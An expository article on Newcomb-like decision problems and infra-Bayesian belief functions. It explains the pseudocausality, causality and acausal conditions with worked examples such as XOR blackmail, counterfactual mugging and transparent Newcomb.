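# Consistency requirements on beliefs about policies in Newcomb-like decision problems

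## Newcomb-like problems and beliefs about what each policy leads to

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In most textbook problems, the outcome depends only on chance and on what the agent actually does. In a Newcomb-like problem, someone has predicted the agent's behaviour and arranged the situation based on that prediction. The outcome can then depend on the agent's whole plan, including what it would do in situations that never come up.

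To choose well in a Newcomb-like problem, an agent needs a belief about what could happen under each policy it might adopt. These beliefs should be related. Suppose an agent thinks a disaster is possible under one policy, and a second policy differs only in what the agent would do in a situation that never arises if the disaster happens. It would be odd if the agent could make the disaster impossible by switching to the second policy. Consistency requirements on beliefs about policies forbid or limit such cases. The central requirement, pseudocausality, comes from infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) that uses sets of probability distributions instead of the single distribution used in ordinary Bayesian theory.

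### The standard problems

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-box") or only box B ("one-box"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box, and she has already left. On average, a one-boxer gets $990,000 and a two-boxer gets $11,000. If the predictor is never wrong, they get $1,000,000 and $1,000. Many accounts call this perfect predictor Omega.

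Gary Drescher's 2006 variant makes both boxes transparent, so the agent sees whether box B is full before choosing. In this problem, called the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy contrasts it with an empty-dependent version, in which the predictor leaves box B empty if and only if she predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty.

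A plan for either version has two parts, one for a full box and one for an empty box, which makes four plans. Authors number them in clashing ways, so it is safer to name them in words. With a perfect predictor, the agent sees and receives the following:

| Plan | Full-dependent version | Empty-dependent version |
|---|---|---|
| One-box on full, one-box on empty | Full box, $1,000,000 | Full box, $1,000,000 |
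| One-box on full, two-box on empty | Full box, $1,000,000 | Empty box, $1,000 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | Empty box, $0 | Full box, $1,001,000 |
| Two-box on full, two-box on empty | Empty box, $1,000 | Empty box, $1,000 |

To get the million in the full-dependent version, an agent has to leave a visible $1,000 behind while looking at a full box. That may seem perverse, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a story by Derek Parfit has the same structure, and many people's intuitions about it go the other way. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, but only people who would pay get the ride.

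In the empty-dependent version, the best plan is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. An agent with this plan never sees an empty box, because it would one-box and get nothing if it did.

XOR blackmail is named after the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter in only two cases: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains all this. Her policy affects when she receives the letter, but not whether the house has termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. An agent who would pay loses $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the house has no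 termites and $1,000,000 in the other 1%, an expected loss of $10,990. An agent who would refuse has an expected loss of $10,000.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced the problem with different figures. In that version, an agent that trades on the stock market faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. An agent that pays expects to lose $100.2 million, while one that refuses expects to lose $0.6 million.

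The last standard problem is counterfactual mugging. In the original statement, *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and the plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin lands tails, paying looks like a pure loss of $100. Kosoy's version swaps heads and tails and raises the prize to $1,000,000, which makes the plan to pay worth $499,950 on average.

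### How rival theories choose

A follower of causal decision theory picks the action with the best effects, holding fixed everything the action does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of box B are already fixed, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the probability that the box is full. The causal decision theorist therefore two-boxes.

A follower of evidential decision theory picks the action that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it. This agent one-boxes because one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full. It also pays the blackmailer in the termite case because, once the letter has arrived, paying implies that there are no termites.

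Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction, since a good predictor has in effect worked out the same function, but it doesn't imagine any change in whether the house has termites. Such an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, does the same in the transparent version when it sees that the box is full, and refuses to pay the blackmailer.

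Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent choose a complete mapping from observations to actions before taking any observation into account, and then follow it. Like the functional theorist, the updateless agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that others may also be computing. It pays in counterfactual mugging because the plan to pay had a higher expected value before the toss. Causal and evidential agents refuse because they consider only what is best given that the coin has come up tails. Both also two-box when they see that the transparent box is full, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, so a predictor who foresees this leaves the box empty.

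Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing whole plans. An agent that does this loses no options, because it can always pick the plan of doing whatever looks best after each observation. But an agent that decides afresh after each observation cannot always follow the best plan. Many causal decision theorists still hold that two-boxing is rational and that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people.

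Whichever side is right, an agent that compares plans has to know what each plan would lead to, and the theories differ over how it could know this. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing which facts would change along with its decision. They say that deriving this graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Infra-Bayesianism instead describes the agent's beliefs about each plan directly and sets conditions on which combinations of beliefs are acceptable.

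### Histories, policies and sets of distributions

A history is one complete sequence of actions and observations. In the transparent Newcomb problem, one history is "full, one-box, $1,000,000", in which the agent sees a full box, takes only that box, and sees that it has received $1,000,000. Some authors call a history a "destiny".

A policy is a plan that specifies which action to take after every possible sequence of observations, including sequences the agent will never encounter. The four plans in the table are policies.

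A history is compatible with a policy if every action in the history is the one the policy prescribes. Compatibility puts no restriction on the observations. The history "empty, two-box, $1,000" is therefore compatible with both "two-box on full, two-box on empty" and "one-box on full, two-box on empty". These policies differ only in what they prescribe for a full box, and the box is empty in this history, so an observer could not tell from it which of the two policies the agent had.

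The support of a probability distribution over histories is the set of histories with probability above zero. If an agent follows a given policy, every history in the support must be compatible with that policy, because the agent does only what the policy prescribes.

An ordinary environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the actions and observations so far. In a policy-dependent environment, those probabilities may also depend on the policy itself. Omega's game is policy-dependent because whether the agent sees a full box, before it has done anything, depends on what it would do with one. Once the policy is fixed, either kind of environment gives a single probability distribution over histories. For example, in counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying leads to "tails, pay, −$100" or "heads, +$10,000", each with probability one half.

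An agent often does not know the rule well enough to settle on one distribution. Infra-Bayesianism represents this ignorance by a set of distributions, an idea borrowed from the older field of imprecise probability. Kosoy's simplest example has two possible outcomes. A Bayesian would give one of them a definite probability, such as 0.4, while an agent with imprecise beliefs might say only that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45.

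A set of distributions can express a partial description of the world. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an endless string is zero corresponds to the set of all distributions that make this certain, whatever they imply about the odd-numbered bits. If the agent averaged these into one distribution, it would make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, about which it knows nothing. Such sets are a natural way to represent predictors, because an agent can hardly contain an exact model of a being that is itself modelling the agent. Kosoy therefore treats Newcomb-like problems as a special case of an agent facing a world too complex for it to describe in full.

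A belief function assigns to each policy π the set Θ(π) of distributions over histories that the agent considers possible if it follows π. Every distribution in Θ(π) is supported only on histories compatible with π. In the basic form of the theory, each set is closed, meaning it contains its limit points, and convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

The agent scores a policy by worst-case evaluation. If U(h) is the utility of history h, the value of π is the lowest expected utility over the distributions held possible for it:

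V(π) = min { E_P[U] : P ∈ Θ(π) }

The agent then chooses a policy that maximizes V(π). With the earlier interval from 0.3 to 0.45, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens has a worst-case value of $0.30, and a ticket that pays $1 if it does not happen has a worst-case value of $0.55. These add up to less than $1 because the agent doesn't know the probability, and the worst case for each ticket is at a different end of the interval. Adding mixtures of distributions never lowers the minimum, since the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of the distributions it combines. An example can therefore list a few distributions and omit their mixtures.

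An agent may also consider several hypotheses, each with its own set. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages these worst cases, weighted by how likely it finds each hypothesis. The agent is pessimistic only about questions that a hypothesis leaves open.

Some of the literature uses losses instead of utilities. In the introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, for instance, the agent minimises its greatest expected loss. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the loss is L = 1 − U, where U is the utility. A policy's greatest expected loss is then one minus its lowest expected utility, so minimising the former selects the same policies as maximising the latter. Dollar amounts can be shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of policies.

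The agent makes this comparison before it observes anything. Kosoy explains that if the agent chose a policy by its worst case and then simply updated each distribution in the set on what it saw, it could come to reject its own plan. In her example, counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying looks good while the agent considers both outcomes of the coin flip, but bad once it discards the one that didn't happen.

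### A possibility that goes missing

Nothing in the definition of a belief function ties Θ(π) to the set for any other policy. A small invented case brings out the trouble. An agent is about to see a light, either green or red. If it is red, the agent can do nothing and ends up with utility 0.1. If it is green, the agent presses the left button or the right button. There are two policies, "left on green" and "right on green", and the agent believes the following:

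| Policy | Distributions held possible | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Left on green | Certainly green, utility 0.9; or certainly red, utility 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right on green | Certainly green, utility 0.5 | 0.5 |

Worst-case evaluation favours the right button, although the left button pays more whenever there is a button to press. This preference arises only because the agent considers a red light possible under the policy of pressing left but not under the policy of pressing right. If "certainly red" were added to the set for "right on green", the two policies would tie at 0.1.

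Under both policies, the agent presses nothing if the light is red, so the policies differ only in what they prescribe on green. The distribution "certainly red" gives green a probability of zero, so it is compatible with both policies. Is the agent entitled to consider this distribution possible under one policy but not the other?

Whether the omission is a mistake depends on what controls the light. If the light depends on wiring that the agent does not understand and that has no connection with its plans, the omission is a mistake. The agent has dismissed a danger because it changed its mind about which button to press, even though it will never get to press that button if the danger is real. But if a perfect predictor controls the light and always shows green to an agent who would press right, but not necessarily to one who would press left, the omission is correct. An agent that put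 the red light back would then ignore a real advantage of the right button. The table of beliefs is the same in both cases. Each policy's set is also unobjectionable on its own, so a condition that rules out the mistake has to compare the sets of different policies.

The full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem raises the same question with a million dollars at stake. The policies "one-box on full, two-box on empty" and "two-box on full, two-box on empty" differ only when the box is full. Under the second, the agent expects an empty box and $1,000. The distribution that makes this outcome certain is also compatible with the first policy, because it gives a full box probability zero. If the agent may exclude this distribution from its beliefs about the first policy, that policy is worth $1,000,000. If the agent must include it, the policy's worst case drops to $1,000, and worst-case evaluation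 no longer gives the agent any reason to prefer it.

This question does not arise in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who faces a perfect predictor expects the history "two-box, $1,000". A one-boxer never two-boxes, so this history cannot belong to the one-boxer's set. In counterfactual mugging, the refuser's distribution likewise gives probability one half to a history in which the agent refuses, which rules it out for an agent who pays. Omitting one policy's distribution from another policy's set needs a justification only when the distribution would fit both policies equally well.

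Pseudocausality settles all such cases with one rule. If a distribution is possible under one policy, it must also be possible under any other policy that differs only in situations to which the distribution gives probability zero. This is the cautious answer for an agent that doesn't know how outcomes depend on its policy, but in the full-dependent game it puts the empty box back among the outcomes considered possible for a one-boxer.

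## Pseudocausality, the basic condition

Appel set out pseudocausality in 2020, in joint work with Kosoy. The definition needs two pieces of notation: C(π) is the set of all histories compatible with the policy π, and supp(P) is the support of the distribution P. A belief function Θ is pseudocausal if the following holds for all policies π and π′ and every distribution P:

if P ∈ Θ(π) and supp(P) ⊆ C(π′), then P ∈ Θ(π′)

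The condition applies to any distribution P that the agent considers possible under π. If every action in the histories to which P gives positive probability is the one that π′ prescribes, then P fits π′, and the agent must also consider P possible under π′. If even one action in these histories differs, P does not fit π′, and the condition imposes no requirement.

This is the same rule as the one about differences at probability zero. Every history in the support of P is compatible with π. If these histories are all compatible with π′ as well, the two policies prescribe the same action at every point the histories pass through, so they can differ only in situations that have probability zero under P.

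The condition is symmetric in π and π′, so among the distributions that fit both policies, the agent must consider the same ones possible under each. The definition does not specify which belief to change when the two sets violate this requirement. In the example of the green or red light, the agent could satisfy the condition either by adding "certainly red" to its beliefs about the right button or by dropping it from its beliefs about the left button. Dropping it would be reckless if the agent has good reason to think the light could be red.

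Equivalently, a pseudocausal agent has a single list of distributions that does not depend on its policy. The list contains every distribution that is possible under some policy. By the condition, Θ(π), the set of distributions possible under π, consists of those on the list that fit π. A policy can therefore help the agent only by ruling out a bad distribution, which it does by prescribing a different action somewhere in that distribution's support.

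We don't need to check the condition separately for mixtures. A mixture fits π′ only if every distribution in it fits π′. If those distributions all belong to Θ(π′), the mixture does too.

The 2020 definition is somewhat more general than the version above. It replaces P with a pair (m, b), where m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be one, and b is utility the agent is sure to get. When the agent updates on an observation, the utility it expected from histories that did not happen goes into b. This keeps the agent from ignoring those histories and rejecting its own plan. The condition tests only the support of m, but it carries the whole pair over to the other policy. The definition also covers partial policies, which leave some situations undecided. It applies to beliefs that leave out Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of unlimited utility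 that the agent would receive for acting against a prediction. In the problems below, m is an ordinary distribution and b is zero.

### Why a difference at probability zero should not matter

The argument for the condition starts from an ordinary environment, in which observations depend on what the agent has done so far and not on the policy behind it. Let e(o | past) be the probability that the environment e produces the observation o after a given past. When an agent with policy π meets e, the history h = o₁a₁o₂a₂…oₙ has the probability

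P(h) = e(o₁) × e(o₂ | o₁a₁) × … × e(oₙ | o₁a₁…oₙ₋₁aₙ₋₁)

if h is compatible with π, and zero if it is not. The policy appears nowhere in the product. It only determines which histories can have a probability above zero.

Suppose the agent switches to another policy π′ that P fits. Every history in the support of P is compatible with π′, so each keeps its probability. These probabilities add up to one, so every other history has probability zero. The two policies therefore produce the same distribution against e, and an observer could not tell which one the agent was following.

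If the agent considers P possible under π because it considers e possible, it has the same reason to consider P possible under π′. It could rule out P under π′ only by ruling out e, and changing its policy gives it no evidence about which environment it is in.

This argument also counts against some beliefs that pseudocausality allows. Suppose the agent with the light believes that the light will be green with 1% probability if its policy is to press left, and will certainly be green if its policy is to press right. The policy of pressing left is then worth 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108, and the policy of pressing right is worth 0.5. If the light depends only on some wiring, this is almost the same mistake as before. But pseudocausality allows it, because the distribution for the policy of pressing left now gives 1% probability to a history in which the agent presses left, and so does not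 fit the policy of pressing right. Ruling out this mistake requires the stronger condition that the agent's beliefs are causal, meaning that they come from letting every policy interact with the same set of ordinary environments.

In XOR blackmail, the letter arrives before the agent has done anything, yet an agent who would pay receives it 99% of the time and an agent who would refuse receives it only 1% of the time. No single ordinary environment behaves like this, because the letter's probability would have to depend on the agent's policy before the agent acts. Pseudocausality is deliberately loose enough to let the agent believe in this dependence.

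The argument does not cover a predictor who can work out what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Such a predictor may be able to distinguish two policies that lead to identical behaviour, and so treat the agents who hold them differently. Pseudocausality thus amounts to assuming that outcomes do not depend on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. Only some of the standard problems satisfy this assumption.

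### Problems that meet the condition

When the agent knows the rules of the game, each policy leads to one known distribution, so each set Θ(π) has a single member. Pseudocausality then requires that if the distribution for one policy fits another policy, the two policies have the same distribution. The distributions below for Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging follow *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses "pseudocausality" for a weaker condition that depends on the payoffs.

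Newcomb's problem satisfies pseudocausality because every history includes the agent's choice, so neither policy's distribution is compatible with the other policy. The predictor's accuracy makes no difference. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a one-boxer has a 1% chance of "one-box, $0", but the agent still takes one box in that history.

The same reasoning covers any problem with a single decision that the agent is certain to face, such as Death in Damascus. Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can go to either city or, in one version, pay for a coin toss that Death cannot predict. Whatever the agent chooses is part of the history, so the problem satisfies pseudocausality.

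XOR blackmail is a closer call, because the agent does not always receive the letter. With a 1% chance of termites, the two policies lead to the following distributions:

| Policy | Probability 99% | Probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter, pay, −$1,000 | No letter, −$1,000,000 |
| Refuse | No letter, $0 | Letter, refuse, −$1,000,000 |

The distribution for paying does not fit the policy of refusing. The distribution for refusing almost fits the policy of paying, since 99% of its probability lies on a history in which the agent never has to respond to a letter. But the other 1% lies on a history in which the agent refuses, which a payer would never do, so the problem satisfies pseudocausality. The agent can keep its correct beliefs about both policies, and it refuses to pay.

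The coin has the same effect in counterfactual mugging, because it puts half of the refuser's distribution on a history in which the agent refuses. An agent who would pay can therefore count on receiving $10,000 if the coin lands heads, and the plan to pay keeps its value of $4,950.

The full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem satisfies pseudocausality as long as the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she is wrong with probability ε > 0. An agent who would two-box on seeing a full box then finds an empty box with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε finds a full one and takes both boxes. A policy that one-boxes on seeing a full box can't produce that second history, so the distribution is incompatible with every such policy, however small ε is.

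### Visible boxes and a perfect predictor

If ε is exactly zero, the problem fails the pseudocausality condition. For each policy, the table shows the one distribution it leads to, the distribution the condition adds, and the worst case before and after the addition.

| Policy | Original distribution | Distribution added | Worst case before | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box on full, one-box on empty | Full, one-box, $1,000,000 | Empty, one-box, $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
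| One-box on full, two-box on empty | Full, one-box, $1,000,000 | Empty, two-box, $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | Empty, one-box, $0 | None | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box on full, two-box on empty | Empty, two-box, $1,000 | None | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The additions come from checking each original distribution against the other policies. "Full, one-box, $1,000,000" fits only the two policies that one-box on full, and the beliefs about both already include it. "Empty, two-box, $1,000" comes from the policy of always two-boxing and also fits "one-box on full, two-box on empty", so the condition adds it to the beliefs about that policy. Similarly, "empty, one-box, $0" comes from the policy "two-box on full, one-box on empty" and also fits the policy of always one-boxing, so the condition adds it to the beliefs about always one-boxing.

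The agent cannot avoid these additions by deleting the distributions from the sets they came from. "Empty, two-box, $1,000" is the only possible outcome for an agent who always two-boxes. Deleting it would leave no distributions in the set for that policy, and a belief function must have at least one for every policy.

After the additions, the two policies that two-box on an empty box tie for first at $1,000, although one of them would actually earn $1,000,000. The supra-POMDP model (a formal model of repeated play) in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* ranks the policies the same way by loss. If the loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, the greatest expected loss is 0.999 for both policies that two-box on empty and 1 for the other two. An agent that relies on this model learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy.

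When policies tie, the agent may pick the better one by luck, but a small change to the game removes that chance. Suppose the agent can take $2,000 and leave before it sees the boxes. The condition does not add the history "leave, $2,000" to the beliefs about any policy of staying, because an agent following such a policy never leaves. It also adds nothing to the beliefs about leaving, because every history in which the agent stays contradicts that policy. The worst case is $2,000 for leaving and at most $1,000 for staying. The agent therefore leaves, although it could have had $1,000,000 by staying with a plan to one-box if it saw a full box.

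In this game, the condition contradicts the stated rules. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would one-box on full will never see an empty box. The condition still makes the agent allow for one, because nothing the agent sees or does in the history "empty, two-box, $1,000" shows whether the predictor was right. She may have correctly predicted that the agent would two-box on full, or wrongly predicted this of an agent who would one-box.

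### Preventing bad situations and bringing about good ones

Appel explains why some problems fail by asking what would happen if the predictor were wrong. She sets up the game for the policy she expects, while the agent follows the policy it actually has. If the agent reaches the decision that she got wrong, it refutes her prediction by acting differently. The chance of this is as follows, assuming in the last two rows that she is right about what the agent would do with an empty box:

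| Problem | Policy the predictor expects | Agent's actual policy | Chance of refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | 100% |
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | 100% |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | 1% |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | 99% |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Pay | 50% |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | 50% |
| Full-dependent transparent Newcomb | Two-box on full | One-box on full | 0% |
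| Full-dependent transparent Newcomb | One-box on full | Two-box on full | 100% |

Each figure is the probability that the expected policy's distribution gives to histories that contradict the actual policy. A figure of zero means that the distribution fits the actual policy, so the condition requires the agent to take that distribution into account. The only zero is for an agent who would one-box on a full box but whom the predictor expects to two-box. The predictor therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent never faces the full box, where its choice would show that the prediction was false.

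Appel distinguishes two kinds of commitment on this basis. In many Newcomb-like problems, the agent does best by committing to an action that looks costly at the time. A perfect predictor usually causes no trouble when the commitment makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising, but can cause the kind of failure just described when the commitment makes a good situation worse to bring it about.

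A blackmail example shows why prevention is usually safe. A blackmailer whose predictions are never wrong threatens only people she expects to pay her $1,000. If someone refused after a threat, she would do $10,000 of damage. An agent who would pay is certain of "threat, pay, −$1,000", and an agent who would refuse is certain of "no threat, $0", because the policy of refusing prevents the threat. The first distribution includes paying, so it does not fit the policy of refusing, and the condition adds nothing to the beliefs about refusing. The worst case for refusing stays at $0, so the agent refuses.

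Strictly, this game also fails the definition. The outcome "no threat, $0" is consistent with the policy of paying, but the beliefs about that policy don't include it, so the condition adds it. This outcome is better than what a payer already expects, so the worst case for paying stays at −$1,000. The violation is harmless, as is one in the empty-dependent transparent Newcomb problem. Appel's line is therefore more useful for identifying which violations can mislead the agent than for testing which games satisfy the definition. Adding a distribution can never raise a policy's worst case, so the danger is always that the agent will undervalue a good policy.

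The difference is where the agent would have to make a sacrifice. To rule out a bad distribution, a pseudocausal agent must act differently in some situation that the distribution includes. The person who refuses blackmail does this, because she would refuse in the situation she wants to avoid. An agent that one-boxes when the box is full gives up $1,000 in the situation it hopes for. The bad distribution, in which the box is empty, does not include that situation, so nothing the agent would do there contradicts the distribution.

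Parfit's story of the driver in the desert fails for the same reason if the driver's predictions are never wrong. She leaves behind any traveller who would refuse to pay on arrival. A history in which the traveller dies in the desert contains no decision about payment, so it also fits the policy of paying, and the condition adds it to the beliefs about that policy. Death is then the worst case for both policies, so a traveller who judges policies by their worst case has no reason to choose the policy of paying.

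Counterfactual mugging resembles these failures, since the agent gives up $100 for the sake of a prize, but it meets the condition because Omega asks for the $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it has predicted. An agent who would pay therefore has a 50% chance of proving a prediction of refusal wrong. Any chance above zero would be enough. Two of the repairs that Appel proposed for perfect predictors work by giving the agent some chance, however small, of reaching the full box.

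## Causal and acausal beliefs, the stronger and the weaker alternative

Infra-Bayesianism has two alternatives to pseudocausality. Causality is a strictly stronger condition, under which the agent's policy can affect the outcome only through the actions it feeds into an ordinary environment. Acausal beliefs need not satisfy any condition linking one policy to another, so they can describe even the perfect predictor in the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem.

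### The causality condition

Appel's 2020 definition of causality uses families of distributions, where a family assigns one distribution P_π to each policy π. A family is consistent if, for every sequence of actions and observations that ends in an observation, all policies compatible with the sequence give it the same probability. A consistent family is equivalent to an environment, because dividing the probability of a sequence by its probability without the last action and observation gives the probability of that last observation given what preceded it, whatever the policy.

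The belief function Θ is causal if, for every policy π and every distribution P ∈ Θ(π), there is a consistent family such that

P_π = P, and P_π′ ∈ Θ(π′) for every policy π′

So the agent may consider P possible under π only if some environment would produce P under π, and the agent must then consider that environment possible under every other policy. This implies pseudocausality, because an environment that produces P under π also produces P under any other policy consistent with P.

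Causality rules out the mistake that pseudocausality allowed in the light example. There, the agent gave green a probability of 1% if its policy was to press left and 100% if its policy was to press right. An environment that shows green 1% of the time does so under both policies. If the agent adds this environment to its beliefs about pressing right, the worst case for that policy falls from 0.5 to 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.104. The worst case for pressing left is still 0.108, so the agent now prefers the left button, which is the better one.

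### Formal causality

In 2025, Kosoy proposed a simpler test for problems in which each policy π leads to one known distribution P_π. A problem is formally causal if, for all policies π and π′,

P_π(A) = P_π′(A) for every set of histories A ⊆ C(π) ∩ C(π′)

In words, the two distributions must agree on all histories compatible with both policies.

In a problem with finitely many steps and an agent that remembers everything, this condition holds exactly when a single environment generates all the distributions. Suppose two policies differ at only one decision point. Every history that avoids this point is compatible with both policies, so it has the same probability under both. Since probabilities add up to one, the probability of reaching the point is also the same under both. What the agent would do at a decision point therefore cannot affect its probability of getting there.

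Kosoy's test also works where decisions have no such order. One example is the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver passes two identical exits and cannot tell at either one whether he has already passed the other. Kosoy classifies this problem as formally causal.

To prove that a formally causal problem is pseudocausal, suppose P_π fits π′, and let A be the set of histories compatible with both policies.

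1. Every history in the support of P_π is in A, so P_π(A) = 1.
2. By formal causality, P_π′(A) = 1 as well.
3. Both distributions therefore lie entirely within A, where formal causality makes them agree. Hence P_π = P_π′, which is what pseudocausality requires when each policy has one distribution.

XOR blackmail shows that the converse fails. The policies of paying and refusing prescribe the same behaviour when no letter arrives, so the histories compatible with both are those without a letter. The distributions in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* give them these probabilities:

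| History compatible with both policies | If the agent would pay | If the agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No letter, $0 | 0% | 99% |
| No letter, −$1,000,000 | 1% | 0% |
| Total | 1% | 99% |

Formal causality would require the two columns to match. Pseudocausality imposes a requirement only when one of the totals is 100%, so the problem is pseudocausal but not formally causal.

Kosoy's self-coordination problem is another example. Omega tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. The history "heads, A, $4" is compatible with both "always press A" and "A on heads, B on tails", but it has probability one half under the first policy and zero under the second. The problem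 is still pseudocausal, because the agent sees each side of the coin with probability one half, so any difference between two policies shows up at least half the time.

The best policies here are to press A both times or B both times. A causal or evidential decision theorist who thinks they would be equally likely to press each button if the coin landed the other way expects only about $1.33 from A or B, and so presses C. By contrast, Kosoy shows that evidential and functional decision theory agree on any formally causal problem that can be laid out as a tree of decisions.

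The opaque version of Newcomb's problem is formally causal, since no history is compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing. It can be described by an ordinary environment in which taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so one-boxing is best there. Causal decision theorists two-box because they also claim that someone who in fact one-boxes would have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Kosoy represents such claims with distributions that depend on two policies, the agent's actual policy and the one it imagines following. If the actual policy makes no difference to these distributions, causal decision theory also agrees with functional decision theory on formally causal problems.

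Counterfactual mugging shows what an agent can lose if its beliefs must be causal. An agent that would refuse to pay gets nothing if the coin lands heads. Under causality, this outcome must come from an environment that the agent also allows for when it considers paying. In that environment, a payer still loses $100 on tails but receives nothing on heads, so the worst-case average for paying falls from $4,950 to −$50. The worst case for refusing is still $0, so the agent refuses.

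### Acausal beliefs

In an acausal belief function, each set Θ(π) must still be closed and convex, and the sets must vary continuously with the policy, in a sense explained below. Apart from these conditions, the agent's beliefs about one policy don't restrict its beliefs about another. In the full-dependent transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, the agent can therefore be certain that the box will be full if its policy is to one-box on seeing a full box, and this policy keeps its value of $1,000,000.

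Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a simple agent whose set of possibilities can depend explicitly on its policy. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent one-boxes with a probability p of its choosing. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

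q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent's expected reward is 10q + (1 − p), which increases with p when α is above 0.55 and decreases with p when α is below 0.55. At an accuracy of 90%, for instance, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy.

This is only a limited test of acausal beliefs. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The problem also doesn't require the extra freedom that acausal beliefs allow. Infra-Bayesian theory usually treats randomising as an action in which the agent chooses the settings of a random number generator. If the choice of p is part of the history, no history is compatible with two different values of p, and the problem is formally causal.

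### Updateless choice in the worst case

A theorem from 2020 connects acausal beliefs to updateless decision theory. Let S be a set of policy-dependent environments, and for each policy π, form Θ(π) from the distributions that π produces in those environments. The policies with the highest worst-case value V(π) are then exactly those that maximise the lowest expected utility over S. Turning these distributions into a full acausal belief function requires adding mixtures and limit points, which doesn't change the worst case. It sometimes also requires shifting and rescaling the values of all policies together, which doesn't change their ranking.

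If S contains only one environment, V(π) is, up to this rescaling, the expected utility of π in that environment, and the agent makes the same choice as an updateless agent. If S contains several, the agent makes a cautious version of the updateless choice. The environments may contain noisy predictors instead of accurate ones, or may not depend on the policy at all.

Suppose, for instance, that an agent faces transparent boxes and a perfect predictor but doesn't know whether the game is full-dependent or empty-dependent. The set S then contains both games:

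| Plan | Full-dependent | Empty-dependent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box on full, one-box on empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box on full, two-box on empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box on full, one-box on empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Two-box on full, two-box on empty | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With acausal beliefs, the agent always one-boxes and is sure to get $1,000,000. Pseudocausality would undermine this choice. The history "empty, one-box, $0" is possible for an agent who would two-box on seeing a full box and one-box on seeing an empty one, and it also fits the plan of always one-boxing. If the agent must add this history to its beliefs about that plan, the plan's worst case falls to $0, and it goes from ranking first to tying for last.

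The theorem assumes that the agent already has the right set of environments. As Appel acknowledges, it does not show that an agent could learn which kind of game it is in.

### Changes of policy in the distant future

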